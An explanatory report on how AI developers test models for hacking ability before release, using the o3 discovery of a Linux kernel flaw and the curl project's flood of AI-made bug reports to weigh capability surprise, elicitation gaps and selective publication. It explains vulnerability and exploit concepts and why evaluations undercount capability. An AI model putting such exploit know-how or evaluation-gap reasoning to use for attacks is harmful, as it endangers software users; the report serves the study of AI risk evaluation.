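# What outside discoveries of software flaws show about AI capability tests before release

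## Three explanations for a discovery made after release

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each new model for dangerous abilities, including skill at breaking into computers, before releasing it. The results help a company decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. They are also how most people outside the company first learn what the model can do.

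Since 2024, several events have put these tests in doubt. A developer tests a model, publishes the results and releases it. Weeks or months later, someone outside the company uses the same model to find a serious, unreported flaw in a widely used program. This happened in May 2025 with OpenAI's o3 model and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. If the test results gave no reason to expect such a discovery, either the tests missed something or the discovery means less than it seems to. It matters which is true because developers use the same kind of test to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release without special protection.

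### Finding a flaw and using it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make the software do what it should not. For example, a program might set aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name and then copy in whatever the user types. A 200-byte name would overwrite the memory next to that space, which programmers call a buffer overflow. Anyone who reads the code and notices the missing length check has found a vulnerability.

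Exploiting the vulnerability is a separate task. An exploit is working code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain some unauthorised effect, such as running the attacker's own commands. Here the attacker must work out what sits beyond the 64 bytes, then choose the extra bytes so that the program jumps to the attacker's instructions instead of crashing. To make this hard, modern systems randomise the layout of memory and run risky programs inside a sandbox, a closed-off area with few privileges. An attacker may therefore need several vulnerabilities, using each one to reach the next.

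Running an exploit shows whether it works. A vulnerability reported without an exploit is unconfirmed until the software's maintainers check it, and it may be a false positive, a report of a flaw that does not exist. Confirmed flaws usually get a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A zero-day is a flaw that the maintainers do not yet know about. No fix exists for it, so even users who install every update are exposed.

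### What a test before release measures

No developer can test a new model on all the world's software, so pre-release evaluations use proxy tasks. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, divides this kind of evaluation into four steps: choosing a measure of the harm, building a proxy task that resembles the harmful one, getting the model to do its best on the proxy, and extrapolating from its score to the harm.

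The simplest proxy for cyber skill is the capture-the-flag puzzle. Its author hides a string of text, the flag, inside a small and deliberately flawed program or website, and a model solves the puzzle by returning the string. A computer can mark thousands of attempts, and scores can rise quickly. OpenAI's models went from 27% in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 76% in November (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. But every puzzle has a solution, whereas a researcher examining a real program with a million lines of code does not know whether there is anything to find.

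Known-bug benchmarks come closer to real work. The tester gives the model a version of real software from before a flaw was fixed and asks it to find the flaw again or write an exploit for it. A benchmark that provides the flaw and asks only for an exploit doesn't measure the ability to find flaws. The model's training data may also include descriptions of the flaw, a problem testers call contamination. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that to address this when testing a model named Astra, the company supplemented a public benchmark with one it built from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The company also had experts direct the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, meaning ones built and configured to resist attack.

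A cyber range is a simulated computer network that the model must break into. It tests whether the model can carry out a long sequence of steps, from first gaining access to controlling the target machine. Often nobody is defending the network, which makes it easier to break into than a real one.

The score on any proxy depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise among the things that change results. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, targets and checks on its output. It lets the model compile a program, feed it a strange input, watch it crash in a debugger and try again, instead of reading the code as text and guessing. The token budget, a measure of the computing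 used, is the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt, counted in words or pieces of words called tokens.

These choices can greatly change a result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an early case. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows in the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. When Google's Project Naptime put the same model in a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation measured and what the same model does with better elicitation.

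Developers know about the gap. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, testers use the strongest settings, the best scaffolds they have and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. They still treat the result as a lower bound. Outsiders have one disadvantage compared with the developer, because the public version of a model may refuse to write an exploit.

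### The developers' written thresholds

Developers turn test scores into decisions by comparing the scores with capability levels written in advance. The second version of OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyber skill. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has four capability thresholds, none of which concerns cyberattacks.

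| Developer and date | Level | What the model must be able to do | Zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | High | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Covers finding and exploiting flaws; does not name zero-days |
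| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Critical | With tools but no human help, develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems; or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | Named |
| Google DeepMind, 17 April 2026 | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI | Not named |
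| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | No cyber level among the four | The four cover known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research | Not named |

Only OpenAI's Critical level includes zero-days in its definition, though High comes close. In December 2025, OpenAI described High more concretely as the ability either to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. Under that description, both levels involve zero-days, but Critical also requires breadth (many systems, all severities) and the absence of a human guide. A typical outside discovery involves one flaw in one program, with a researcher choosing the target, so it can be good evidence for High but is weak evidence for Critical, however serious the flaw.

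A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's written rule for Critical models is to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. A model can receive a rating even if testers haven't seen the ability in action. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. The framework is a companion document for California and European Union law, and it repeats the Critical definition as its third tier.

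OpenAI's wording may soon change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dates from 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the two Critical conditions as written in the table.

Google DeepMind's level depends on "uplift", the extra harm that attackers could do with the model's help. A zero-day found with one of its models would count towards that level only with a further argument about who could use the flaw and what they could already do without the model. The company also sets "alert thresholds" below the level to give warning before a model reaches it. A zero-day found with a Claude model is not by itself relevant to any of Anthropic's four thresholds.

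A critical threshold, with a small c, can also mean a level of capability past which release, or any failure, could do irreversible harm. The written levels are attempts to mark such a point in advance, but they do not coincide with it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 while rating it Critical, on the ground that strengthened protections made this acceptable. In practice, then, Critical is the point at which OpenAI demands more protection. Google DeepMind recommends less security around a model at its cyber level than around one that could automate AI research, partly because it reasons that automated defence and social adaptation could reduce the damage, which amounts to a judgement that society could recover. The closest match to the broader idea in these documents is Anthropic's threshold, outside cyber, for AI systems that could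 carry out sabotage leading "irreversibly" to higher odds of a later global catastrophe.

### Three explanations

Some discoveries need no special explanation. A developer that rates a model High has said that the model may be able to automate the discovery of vulnerabilities, so an outsider who then uses it to discover one has found something consistent with the test result. Benchmark scores also do not predict which programs contain flaws. A discovery raises a question about the tests only when it shows more skill, or more reliable skill, than the published results led people to expect.

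In that case the model may have an ability that its developer had not predicted, which is called a capability surprise. Barnett and Thiergart explain how a careful developer could miss one. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from that set, so the score may not predict how well the model does on them. A developer could also miss a capability surprise by testing the steps of a task separately. Suppose a working exploit takes five steps, and a model succeeds at each step half the time, independently of the others. It completes the exploit in about 3% of attempts. If its success rate at each step rises to 80%, it completes the exploit in about 33% of attempts. A developer who tests only the individual steps would see the improvement from 50% to 80%, but could miss the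 roughly tenfold increase in completed exploits.

Another possible explanation is that the model already had the ability when the developer tested it, and better tools and more attempts drew it out later. Such gains are predictable. If a model finds a certain flaw in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2%, ten attempts succeed about 18% of the time and a hundred attempts about 87% of the time. A developer who allows ten attempts will most likely record a failure and an outsider who allows a hundred will most likely find the flaw, even though both measured the same model correctly. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that other people may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company does when assessing risk. An outsider may also have years of knowledge of one program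 and can build that knowledge into the scaffold.

The remaining possibility is selective publication. People report successes but not failed attempts or false alarms, so the success rate looks higher than it is. If 500 researchers each spend a weekend using a model to look for flaws in a program they know, and only the five who find a real flaw write about it, readers will see five successes and no failures. Those five flaws are real and still need fixing, but readers will overestimate how often the model would succeed for the next person who tries.

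All three explanations can apply to the same discovery. A new model may be better than its developer predicted, an outsider's scaffold may then double its success rate, and the public may hear only about its best results. Elicitation and selective publication also overlap, because a hundred attempts by one researcher give the same chance of finding a flaw as one attempt each by a hundred researchers. The difference is who keeps the record of failures. A low success rate is not always reassuring, because an attacker whose tools can automatically test whether an exploit works can easily discard the failures, while a volunteer maintainer must read every false report.

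### Three checks

Each explanation predicts something different about what would happen if people ran the work again, or counted it properly.

One check is to rerun older models on the same bug with the same files, prompts, tools and token budget. If the older models fail and the new one succeeds, the ability is new with that model, which favours a capability surprise, provided the developer had not forecast a jump of that size. If older models find the bug about as often, the ability was already publicly available and the discovery depended on a better scaffold or on someone looking in the right place, which favours elicitation. A prompt that names the faulty file and function removes much of the search, so success with it shows less than success from the whole program.

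This check can be unreliable when the older model gets only a few attempts. A model that finds a bug in 5% of its attempts will miss it in all ten of ten attempts about 60% of the time, so ten failures by an older model are almost no evidence that it is worse than a newer model with that rate. A hundred failures would be strong evidence, since a model with a 5% success rate would fail all hundred attempts less than 1% of the time.

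Another check is to run the released model in the developer's original setup, with the same scaffold, budget and number of attempts, on the program where the outsider found the flaw. If it succeeds, the developer's method was strong enough but its choice of tasks missed the ability, which favours a capability surprise. If it fails there but succeeds in the outsider's setup, the elicitation gap is the better explanation. Raising the budget in stages then shows whether success climbs smoothly, as expected if better tools and more attempts explain the discovery, or jumps suddenly.

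This is the hardest check for an outsider to run. Only the developer has the full original setup, and it may have tested a version of the model without the public version's refusals, so a failed rerun could be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. The rerun also needs the exact version that made the discovery, because once a flaw and its fix are public, later models may have been trained on descriptions of them.

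The last check is to count all attempts and all false positives. If a model finds a flaw in 40 of 50 runs and raises two false alarms, selective publication cannot explain the result. If it finds the flaw in 2 of 200 runs and reports 60 flaws that do not exist, selective publication explains much of the surprise, and readers who were told only about the success have been misled about the model's reliability. The count also gives the success rate p, which is needed to judge whether ten attempts in the developer's tests should have been enough.

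Counting attempts has to start before anyone knows the results. A researcher can log every run of an experiment, and a software project can log every report it receives, but no public register covers everyone who used a model to look for flaws in a program and found none.

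## OpenAI's o3 and a flaw in the Linux kernel, May 2025

OpenAI published its pre-release test results for o3 on 16 April 2025 and rated the model below High for cyber skill. Five weeks later, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, by the security researcher Sean Heelan, described how o3 had found a zero-day in the Linux kernel. Heelan sent text to the model through its API, without a scaffold, and read the replies, so o3 could not compile the code, run it or open any file he had not sent.

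The flaw was in ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network using SMB, Windows's file-sharing protocol. Ksmbd takes requests from other machines and runs with the kernel's full privileges, so a memory error there can be serious. Heelan had been auditing it by hand, as a break from building tools around language models, and had already found several bugs. When o3 came out, he used one of them as a quick benchmark and came across the new bug while reading o3's output.

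### The known bug and the new one

Both bugs are use-after-free errors, in which a program releases ("frees") some memory and then mistakenly uses it again. By then the system may have given that memory to another part of the program, and an attacker may have found a way to fill it. The program can crash or, in the worst case, run the attacker's instructions.

ksmbd keeps a record of the user for each session, the period between logging in and logging off. The known bug, CVE-2025-37778, is in the code for logging in through Kerberos, an authentication system. When a client logs in again on a session that is already valid, the code frees the old user record. That would be safe if the code always created a new record or never used the old one again, but Heelan found that an attacker can stop it from creating a new record and make it use the freed one. Spotting this requires following several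 paths through the code. Heelan called it "not trivial", but thought he could explain the whole thing to a colleague in ten minutes.

The new bug, CVE-2025-37899, is in the code for logging off. SMB allows two network connections to share one session, and ksmbd can handle each connection in a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the others. Suppose one thread is writing a file for a client when a logoff request for the same session arrives on the other connection. The thread handling the logoff waits for requests on its own connection to finish, but not for the file-writing thread. It frees the user record, and the file-writing thread then reads memory that no longer holds it. To find the bug, a reader has to picture both threads running at once and notice the one order of events that causes the error. As far as Heelan knew, nobody had publicly described a language model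 finding a bug of that kind before.

The kernel's developers fixed the flaw, and its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NIST's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025), appeared on 20 May. The bug was therefore real, and o3 could not have memorised it, since nobody had published it. Its severity is less clear. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899* lists three scores on a ten-point scale. The cve.org catalogue gives 8.8, treating the bug as one that attackers could easily use over a network to read and change data. The US database gives 7.8. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, gives a preliminary 4.7 because it judged that an attacker would need access to the machine, would find the attack difficult, and could only crash the system. o3's own report described a way to run code inside the kernel, but Heelan published no exploit that would settle the matter, so his experiment provides little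 evidence about using flaws, as opposed to finding them.

### The two experiments

Heelan wanted to know how o3 would perform inside an automated bug-finding system, so he chose the code by a rule that a program could follow. He took the code that handles one SMB command, "session setup", and the functions it calls, to a depth of three calls. He also included the code that receives requests and closes connections, for a total of about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens. He then sent the same prompt 100 times. A language model's output is partly random, so identical prompts can produce different answers.

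o3 found the Kerberos bug in 8 of the 100 runs. Heelan gave the same task to two models from Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 runs out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. In another 66 runs o3 reported no bug, and Heelan counted the remaining 28 reports as false positives. Those figures add up to 102. Perhaps some runs produced more than one report, or perhaps he miscounted. An error of two would not change any conclusion here. He also warned that he had deleted the original code file and had to recreate it for publication, so a rerun might not match exactly.

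For the harder test, Heelan gave o3 the code for every SMB command at once, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens, and again ran it 100 times. o3 found the Kerberos bug once. Among the other runs, he noticed a report of the logoff bug, which was new to him. He mentions "a report" without giving a count. Simon Willison, in a blog entry also titled *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, took this to mean that o3 reported the bug in one run out of 100. Willison wrote the command-line tool that Heelan used to send the prompts.

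| Code supplied | Model | Known bug found | True rates that fit the count (95% level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 lines | o3 | 8 of 100 | 3.5% to 15% |
| 3,300 lines | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3 of 100 | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 3,300 lines | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 100 | up to about 3% |
| 12,000 lines | o3 | 1 of 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% |

### What 100 runs can establish

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, gives an idea of how lucky Heelan was. If o3 had a 1% chance of finding the new bug in each run, ten runs would have found it about 10% of the time and 100 runs about 63% of the time. Heelan would have needed about 300 runs for a 95% chance.

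The discovery shows that o3 could find the bug, but it gives only a rough idea of how often, because the 1% rate is estimated from a single success. One success in 100 runs is consistent with true rates from about 0.03% to 5.4%. At the lowest of these rates, another 100 runs would find the bug less than 3% of the time, and at the highest they would almost always find it.

More runs also help only if p is above zero. All 100 runs used the same prompt and the same files, so if the prompt leaves out something the model needs, a thousand runs may fail the same way. A different prompt or a larger token budget can change p.

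Sonnet 3.5 found the bug in none of its 100 runs, but it may still have been able to find it occasionally. If its success rate is p, the chance that all 100 runs fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives just under 3% as the highest success rate that could plausibly produce no successes. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the upper bound after n failures and no successes is about 3/n. Sonnet 3.5's success rate may therefore have been as high as 3%, the rate Heelan observed for Sonnet 3.7. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a success, a serious burden for any test meant to show that a model lacks an ability.

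Heelan described o3 as a two- to threefold improvement on Sonnet 3.7. In 100 runs each, o3 succeeded 8 times and Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 3 times. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, a split at least as uneven as this would occur about 21% of the time if the models' true success rates were equal. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they call a difference real. If the true rates were 8% and 3%, it would take roughly 350 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference.

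The gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.5 is much harder to attribute to luck. If the models were equally good, a split as uneven as 8 to 0 would occur only about 0.7% of the time. The drop in o3's results from 8 to 1 when Heelan gave it nearly four times as much code is probably real too, since a difference that large would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. A split as uneven as the 3 to 0 between the two Claude models would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

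These tests concern a single bug, and o3 might do better or worse than the other models on the next one. Heelan may also have run the models under different settings. In the discussion thread *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday in the Linux SMB*, the commenter KTibow guessed that Heelan had run Claude without letting it think before answering, because its reports read like a stream of thought. If so, part of the gap came from how Heelan ran the models rather than from what they can do.

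A bigger problem with the comparison is that Heelan reported Claude results only for the smaller test, and no results at all from OpenAI's earlier models. Nobody can tell from his figures whether an older model would have found the logoff bug in 100 runs on the same 12,000 lines. He wrote that, with o3, language models had made "a leap forward" in reasoning about code. His counts support progress since Sonnet 3.5, but they do not show that the ability arrived with o3.

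### What OpenAI had tested

The o3 system card, which reports the model's safety tests, describes two kinds of cyber test that OpenAI ran itself (OpenAI, 2025). One was a set of more than 100 public capture-the-flag puzzles. With a standard kit of hacking tools and 12 attempts at each puzzle, o3 solved 89% of the high-school-level puzzles, 68% of the college-level ones and 59% of the professional-level ones.

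The other test used two cyber ranges. The first imitated a small online shop's network, where the model had to get from initial access to sensitive data in cloud storage. The second had only two machines and a much simpler route. o3 completed neither range, either unaided or with a rough plan from the testers. It succeeded only when they supplied part of the solution code.

OpenAI also had an outside firm, Pattern Labs, test o3. The model had an average success rate of 29% on the firm's "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" challenges, slightly below the 34% of o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside it. Across all the firm's challenges, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI rated o3 below High but warned that better scaffolds or other elicitation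 could raise the scores substantially.

Pattern Labs' vulnerability challenges came closest to what Heelan did. They covered code analysis, and the firm, now called Irregular, has written that models given a target's source code sometimes compiled it to make a practice copy. But none of the tests in the card is described as an audit, in which a model reads thousands of lines of production code and reports a flaw that nobody knows about. A challenge can be harder than an audit, even though it always has a solution, because a model gets no credit for noticing a flaw that it cannot exploit. Heelan needed only a correct description. A model that was good at spotting flaws but poor at exploiting them could therefore find real bugs and still get modest scores.

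Adding Heelan's larger task to OpenAI's tests would probably not have helped. At a 1% success rate, all 12 attempts would miss the Kerberos bug 89% of the time. On the smaller task, with an 8% success rate, at least one of 12 attempts would find it about 63% of the time. An automatic marker that compared each answer with the known Kerberos bug would also have counted o3's report of the logoff bug as a false positive. Heelan recognised it as a discovery because he read the answers himself and knew the code.

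The discovery is also consistent with the rating. A model that automated both the discovery and the exploitation of useful flaws would have counted as High, but here an expert directed the search and checked the results, and the model produced no exploit. The system card contained no figure from which a reader could have predicted the find, and no reason to rule it out.

The card did contain one sign that o3's general abilities were ahead of expectations. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that o3 could complete about half of tasks that take a person 90 minutes, which was above METR's projection from earlier models. The estimate covered general work by AI agents and did not measure skill at auditing code.

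### What Heelan supplied

Heelan used his own knowledge to choose what the model would read. He picked 12,000 of the kernel's tens of millions of lines, from a component where he had already found bugs. A program could follow his rule for the smaller test, but he had set the depth at three calls because it had to be that deep to include everything relevant to the Kerberos bug. A system searching for unknown bugs would have no such basis for choosing the depth.

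Heelan also told o3 to look for "dangling pointers that lead to use-after-free vulnerabilities", meaning old addresses of freed memory. In the same instructions, published as *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, he told it to trace the path from where a request enters the code to where the error happens, and to check every condition on the way. Other files explained how ksmbd works and what an attacker might try. Heelan had not run enough trials to know how much of this helped, and he compared his system prompt to "saying a prayer".

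After reading the output, he put the ratio of true reports to false ones at about 1 to 50, even though the model had been instructed to report nothing rather than risk a false positive. If checking one report took ten minutes, an expert would spend more than eight hours for each real bug found. Someone who knew less about ksmbd would need longer for each report and might dismiss the correct one.

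Heelan learned from one of o3's reports that his proposed fix for the Kerberos bug was not enough. He had suggested clearing the stored address straight after freeing the memory. The logoff code already did that and was still vulnerable, because a second thread can use the address in the short gap between the two steps. When he went back to o3's reports on the Kerberos bug, he found that o3 had made the same mistake in some and pointed out the problem with this kind of fix in others. He doubted that he would have read them all carefully enough to notice, given the number of false reports.

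A commenter on Heelan's post argued that o3's discovery was unsurprising because the new bug was closely related to the one Heelan was using as a test. The commenter also thought it reckless to say that language models reason about code. Heelan replied that by "reasoning" he meant only that o3 could solve the problem, and that he would say the same of a fuzzer, a program that finds bugs by feeding software large numbers of unusual inputs. He added that a tool can be useful even if 99% of its output is nonsense, provided its user can filter the results.

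The reader was right that the two bugs are alike. Both free the same user record too early, and the prompt asked for exactly that type of error. This limits what one can infer about how well o3 would do on an unfamiliar program or a different type of bug. But Heelan was testing whether o3 could find the Kerberos bug, so the model did not have that bug as an example to copy. The new bug also involved two connections sharing a session. Heelan had used that feature to trigger an earlier bug, yet he missed this flaw in his own audit.

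Selective publication explains little within the experiment, because Heelan published how many runs he made and how many failed. It could still affect what readers conclude. He had several ksmbd bugs to use as benchmarks but left the results on the others for a later post, and nobody knows how many other people tried o3 on other programs and found nothing. Elicitation is a better-supported explanation, because an expert chose a small, promising piece of code, named the type of bug and made 100 attempts. A capability surprise remains possible, but showing one would have required a forecast for this kind of task and a run of older models on the larger file.

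Heelan's result was an early one. According to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had used two later models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber, to find 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. OpenAI said it had also used them to build working exploits for 948 of these vulnerabilities that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and that the work cost about $1.21 million.

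## The curl project, where successes and failures were both counted

Heelan could count failures only in his own experiment. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, publish what happens to the security reports they receive, so their figures include wrong reports as well as discoveries. Curl is used in phones, cars, televisions and web services, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has thirty billion installations. It has about 176,000 lines of code, nearly fifteen times as many as Heelan gave o3 in his larger test, and the maintainers have checked it for years with fuzzers and other conventional bug-finding tools.

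The maintainers may confirm a reported vulnerability and give it a CVE. If they decide the code is wrong but an attacker gains nothing from the error, they treat it as "just a bug". They may also find nothing wrong. A report of a plain bug is a false positive as a security claim, but the mistake is real, so a scanner's error rate depends heavily on whether plain bugs count as false positives.

### Worthless reports and the end of the bounty

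In 2019, curl began paying a bounty for genuine vulnerabilities. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them. By then, language models had made it easy to write a report that looked expert but described no real flaw. Stenberg classed about 20% of that year's reports as "AI slop", and only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe a genuine vulnerability. At two reports a week, that is roughly 50 reports and two or three real flaws in six months.

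Three or four members of the seven-person security team worked on each report, and each person spent between 30 minutes and three hours on it. Even at the low end, the team spent about 30 hours of work for every real vulnerability. Heelan's ratio of 1 true report to 50 false ones would have taken even more work, but he did the checking himself and sent the kernel's developers only what he had checked, while many of curl's reporters left the checking to the security team.

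Stenberg tried asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI, banning those who had, and shaming them in public. The Linux news site LWN reported that people soon stopped admitting to AI use and that a banned user could open a new account the next day. The project ended the bounty in January 2026. It also moved its reports to a different website, which Stenberg (2026) called a mistake. It returned to the old site on 1 March but did not restore the bounty.

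The 5% figure is weak evidence of what the models of early 2025 could do, because it mostly reflects people who hoped for a reward and did not check what they sent.

### Outsiders with AI scanners

While the worthless reports were still arriving, a few outsiders began sending useful ones. Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to look for unknown flaws, reported a vulnerability on 11 August 2025. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) called this the first accurate report to curl that seemed to have been made with AI.

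In mid-September a security researcher named Joshua Rogers reported a flaw in curl's code for an old login method. The flaw would have received a CVE if another error hadn't made the faulty code unreachable. Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 suspected problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, a commercial code scanner that uses AI. The maintainers merged about 50 fixes from it, roughly a quarter of the list. The rest included some false positives and many small issues they thought not worth changing. Rogers followed up with lists of 47 and 158 more. Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE, which has its own AI scanner, reported a vulnerability that the maintainers confirmed and about twenty other suspected issues. Within weeks, the total number of reported issues passed 400.

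Most of these were ordinary mistakes, such as mixed-up variables and small memory leaks, so the quarter that led to fixes is not comparable with the 5% of reports that described vulnerabilities. Stenberg was struck by how few were completely false.

He also explained why so much had been left to find. Conventional analysers need a working build of the program, and curl has so many possible builds, for different operating systems and supporting libraries, that nobody can make them all. The AI scanners read the source directly, so they covered code that other tools had barely examined. They could also compare code with its comments, or with the published rules of a network protocol. One report correctly pointed out that curl's code for telnet, an old remote-login protocol, broke the protocol's rules. Another identified a memory leak that had been in plain sight for over a decade.

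The curl project received useful and worthless reports in the same months, when everyone had access to much the same public models. The differences were the scanner built around the model and the person who decided what to send.

### More reports, and better ones

The number of reports then rose sharply. In the week before 11 April 2026, curl received seven and confirmed one, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Most of the reports involved AI and were good, but they tended to describe plain bugs or unclear documentation. By late May more than one report was arriving each day, double the rate of 2025. The pressure led the maintainers to refuse all vulnerability reports throughout July.

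Stenberg (2026) reported that the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, as many as the bounty had produced in about six years. He wrote that slop reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that all of the hundreds of reports in the previous few months had involved AI to some extent.

Stenberg does not give the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities over the whole year, but he puts the average above 11%, and it cannot have exceeded about 57% because about 43% of reports described plain bugs. If curl received one report a day outside its July break, it had about 290 by mid-November, and the 81 vulnerabilities would be a little over a quarter of that total. This estimate is rough because the daily rate varied and some vulnerabilities came from organised audits.

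The most detailed breakdown covers a single batch of reports from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that uses the company's models to search open-source projects at their maintainers' request. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an automated email of 5 November that reported 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five (11%), all of low severity. They classed 36 as plain bugs and three as not even bugs. The remaining report proposed replacing correct code with code that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner had therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, but had wrongly called 40 of the 45 findings vulnerabilities. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so they might have confirmed more of the same reports a year earlier.

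The same service had already produced a report of curl's most serious flaw in almost three years. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a use-after-free error in the code for HTTP/2, a protocol for web traffic. A malicious server could exploit it to run its own code on a machine that was uploading a file. Stenberg rated it high but not critical, because an attack would succeed only with an upload of about the right size and a particular arrangement of memory. He thought an attempted attack would most likely cause a crash.

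### One vulnerability from Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations, saying it was dangerously good at finding security flaws. Stenberg accepted an offer of access but never received it. Instead, someone who had access scanned curl for him and sent him the results on 6 May.

The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the security team checked them for several hours and agreed with one, which was of low severity. Three were false positives that described limitations already in curl's documentation, and the team judged the fifth to be just a bug. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, summarised the outcome as one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives. That is right if a false positive means any report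 that is not a vulnerability, but it leaves out that one of the four was a real bug. The scan also listed about twenty problems that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among those.

He concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the tools he had used before, though he allowed that it might be slightly better and might do better on other programs. He still thought that all modern models were good at finding flaws, and that any project that had not yet used one would probably find a huge number if it did.

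This result is weak evidence that Mythos Preview added little to what existing models could do, because it comes from a single scan. Nobody has repeated the scan or published its token budget, and nobody ran an older model on the same version of curl with the same instructions. The scan also tested only whether the model could find flaws, whereas Anthropic's strongest claims for Mythos Preview included writing exploits.

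Another reading is that earlier tools had already found the bugs that AI could find. AISLE's scanner, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg gave this reading some support, noting that the first tools had more and easier bugs to find.

But many vulnerabilities remained. Stenberg counted 188 published CVEs for curl in May and 215 in his release notes for curl 8.22.0. The following release, in October, was due to fix 22 more. That makes about 49 new vulnerabilities in the five months after the scan. The scan had found one of them. Some of the 49 may have been in newer code, or already known to the maintainers in early May, but probably not most.

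The same thing happened again in August. On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security showed an empty list. According to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, AISLE sent 29 reports within days, which led to six CVEs. Fort was promoting AISLE's product, but Stenberg posted before AISLE's finds, and the maintainers issued the CVEs. Three weeks after Stenberg's post, Tong reported the HTTP/2 flaw. The flaw was almost certainly already in the code when Mythos found nothing, since the project brought forward a release to protect existing users.

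Differences in how people ran the searches fit the evidence better than a weak model or a near absence of findable flaws in curl, neither of which the May scan showed. AISLE's engineers had spent about a year working on curl, and their 35 CVEs are more than any other group has found in it. This favours elicitation as the explanation, but it is only an inference. Testing it would require running Mythos inside AISLE's system, or AISLE's usual models with the instructions from the May scan.

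| Date | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to early July 2025 | All, about two a week | About 5% | Included AI slop, about 20% of all reports |
| September 2025 | Rogers's first list, over 200 | No separate count | About 50 fixes; some false positives, many trivial issues |
| One week in April 2026 | 7 | 1 (14%) | Not broken down |
| May 2026 | 5 from Mythos Preview | 1 (20%) | 1 plain bug, 3 false positives |
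| August 2026 | 29 from AISLE | 6 (21%) | Not broken down |
| November 2026 | 45 from OSS Scanner | 5 (11%) | 36 plain bugs, 3 not bugs, 1 backwards |
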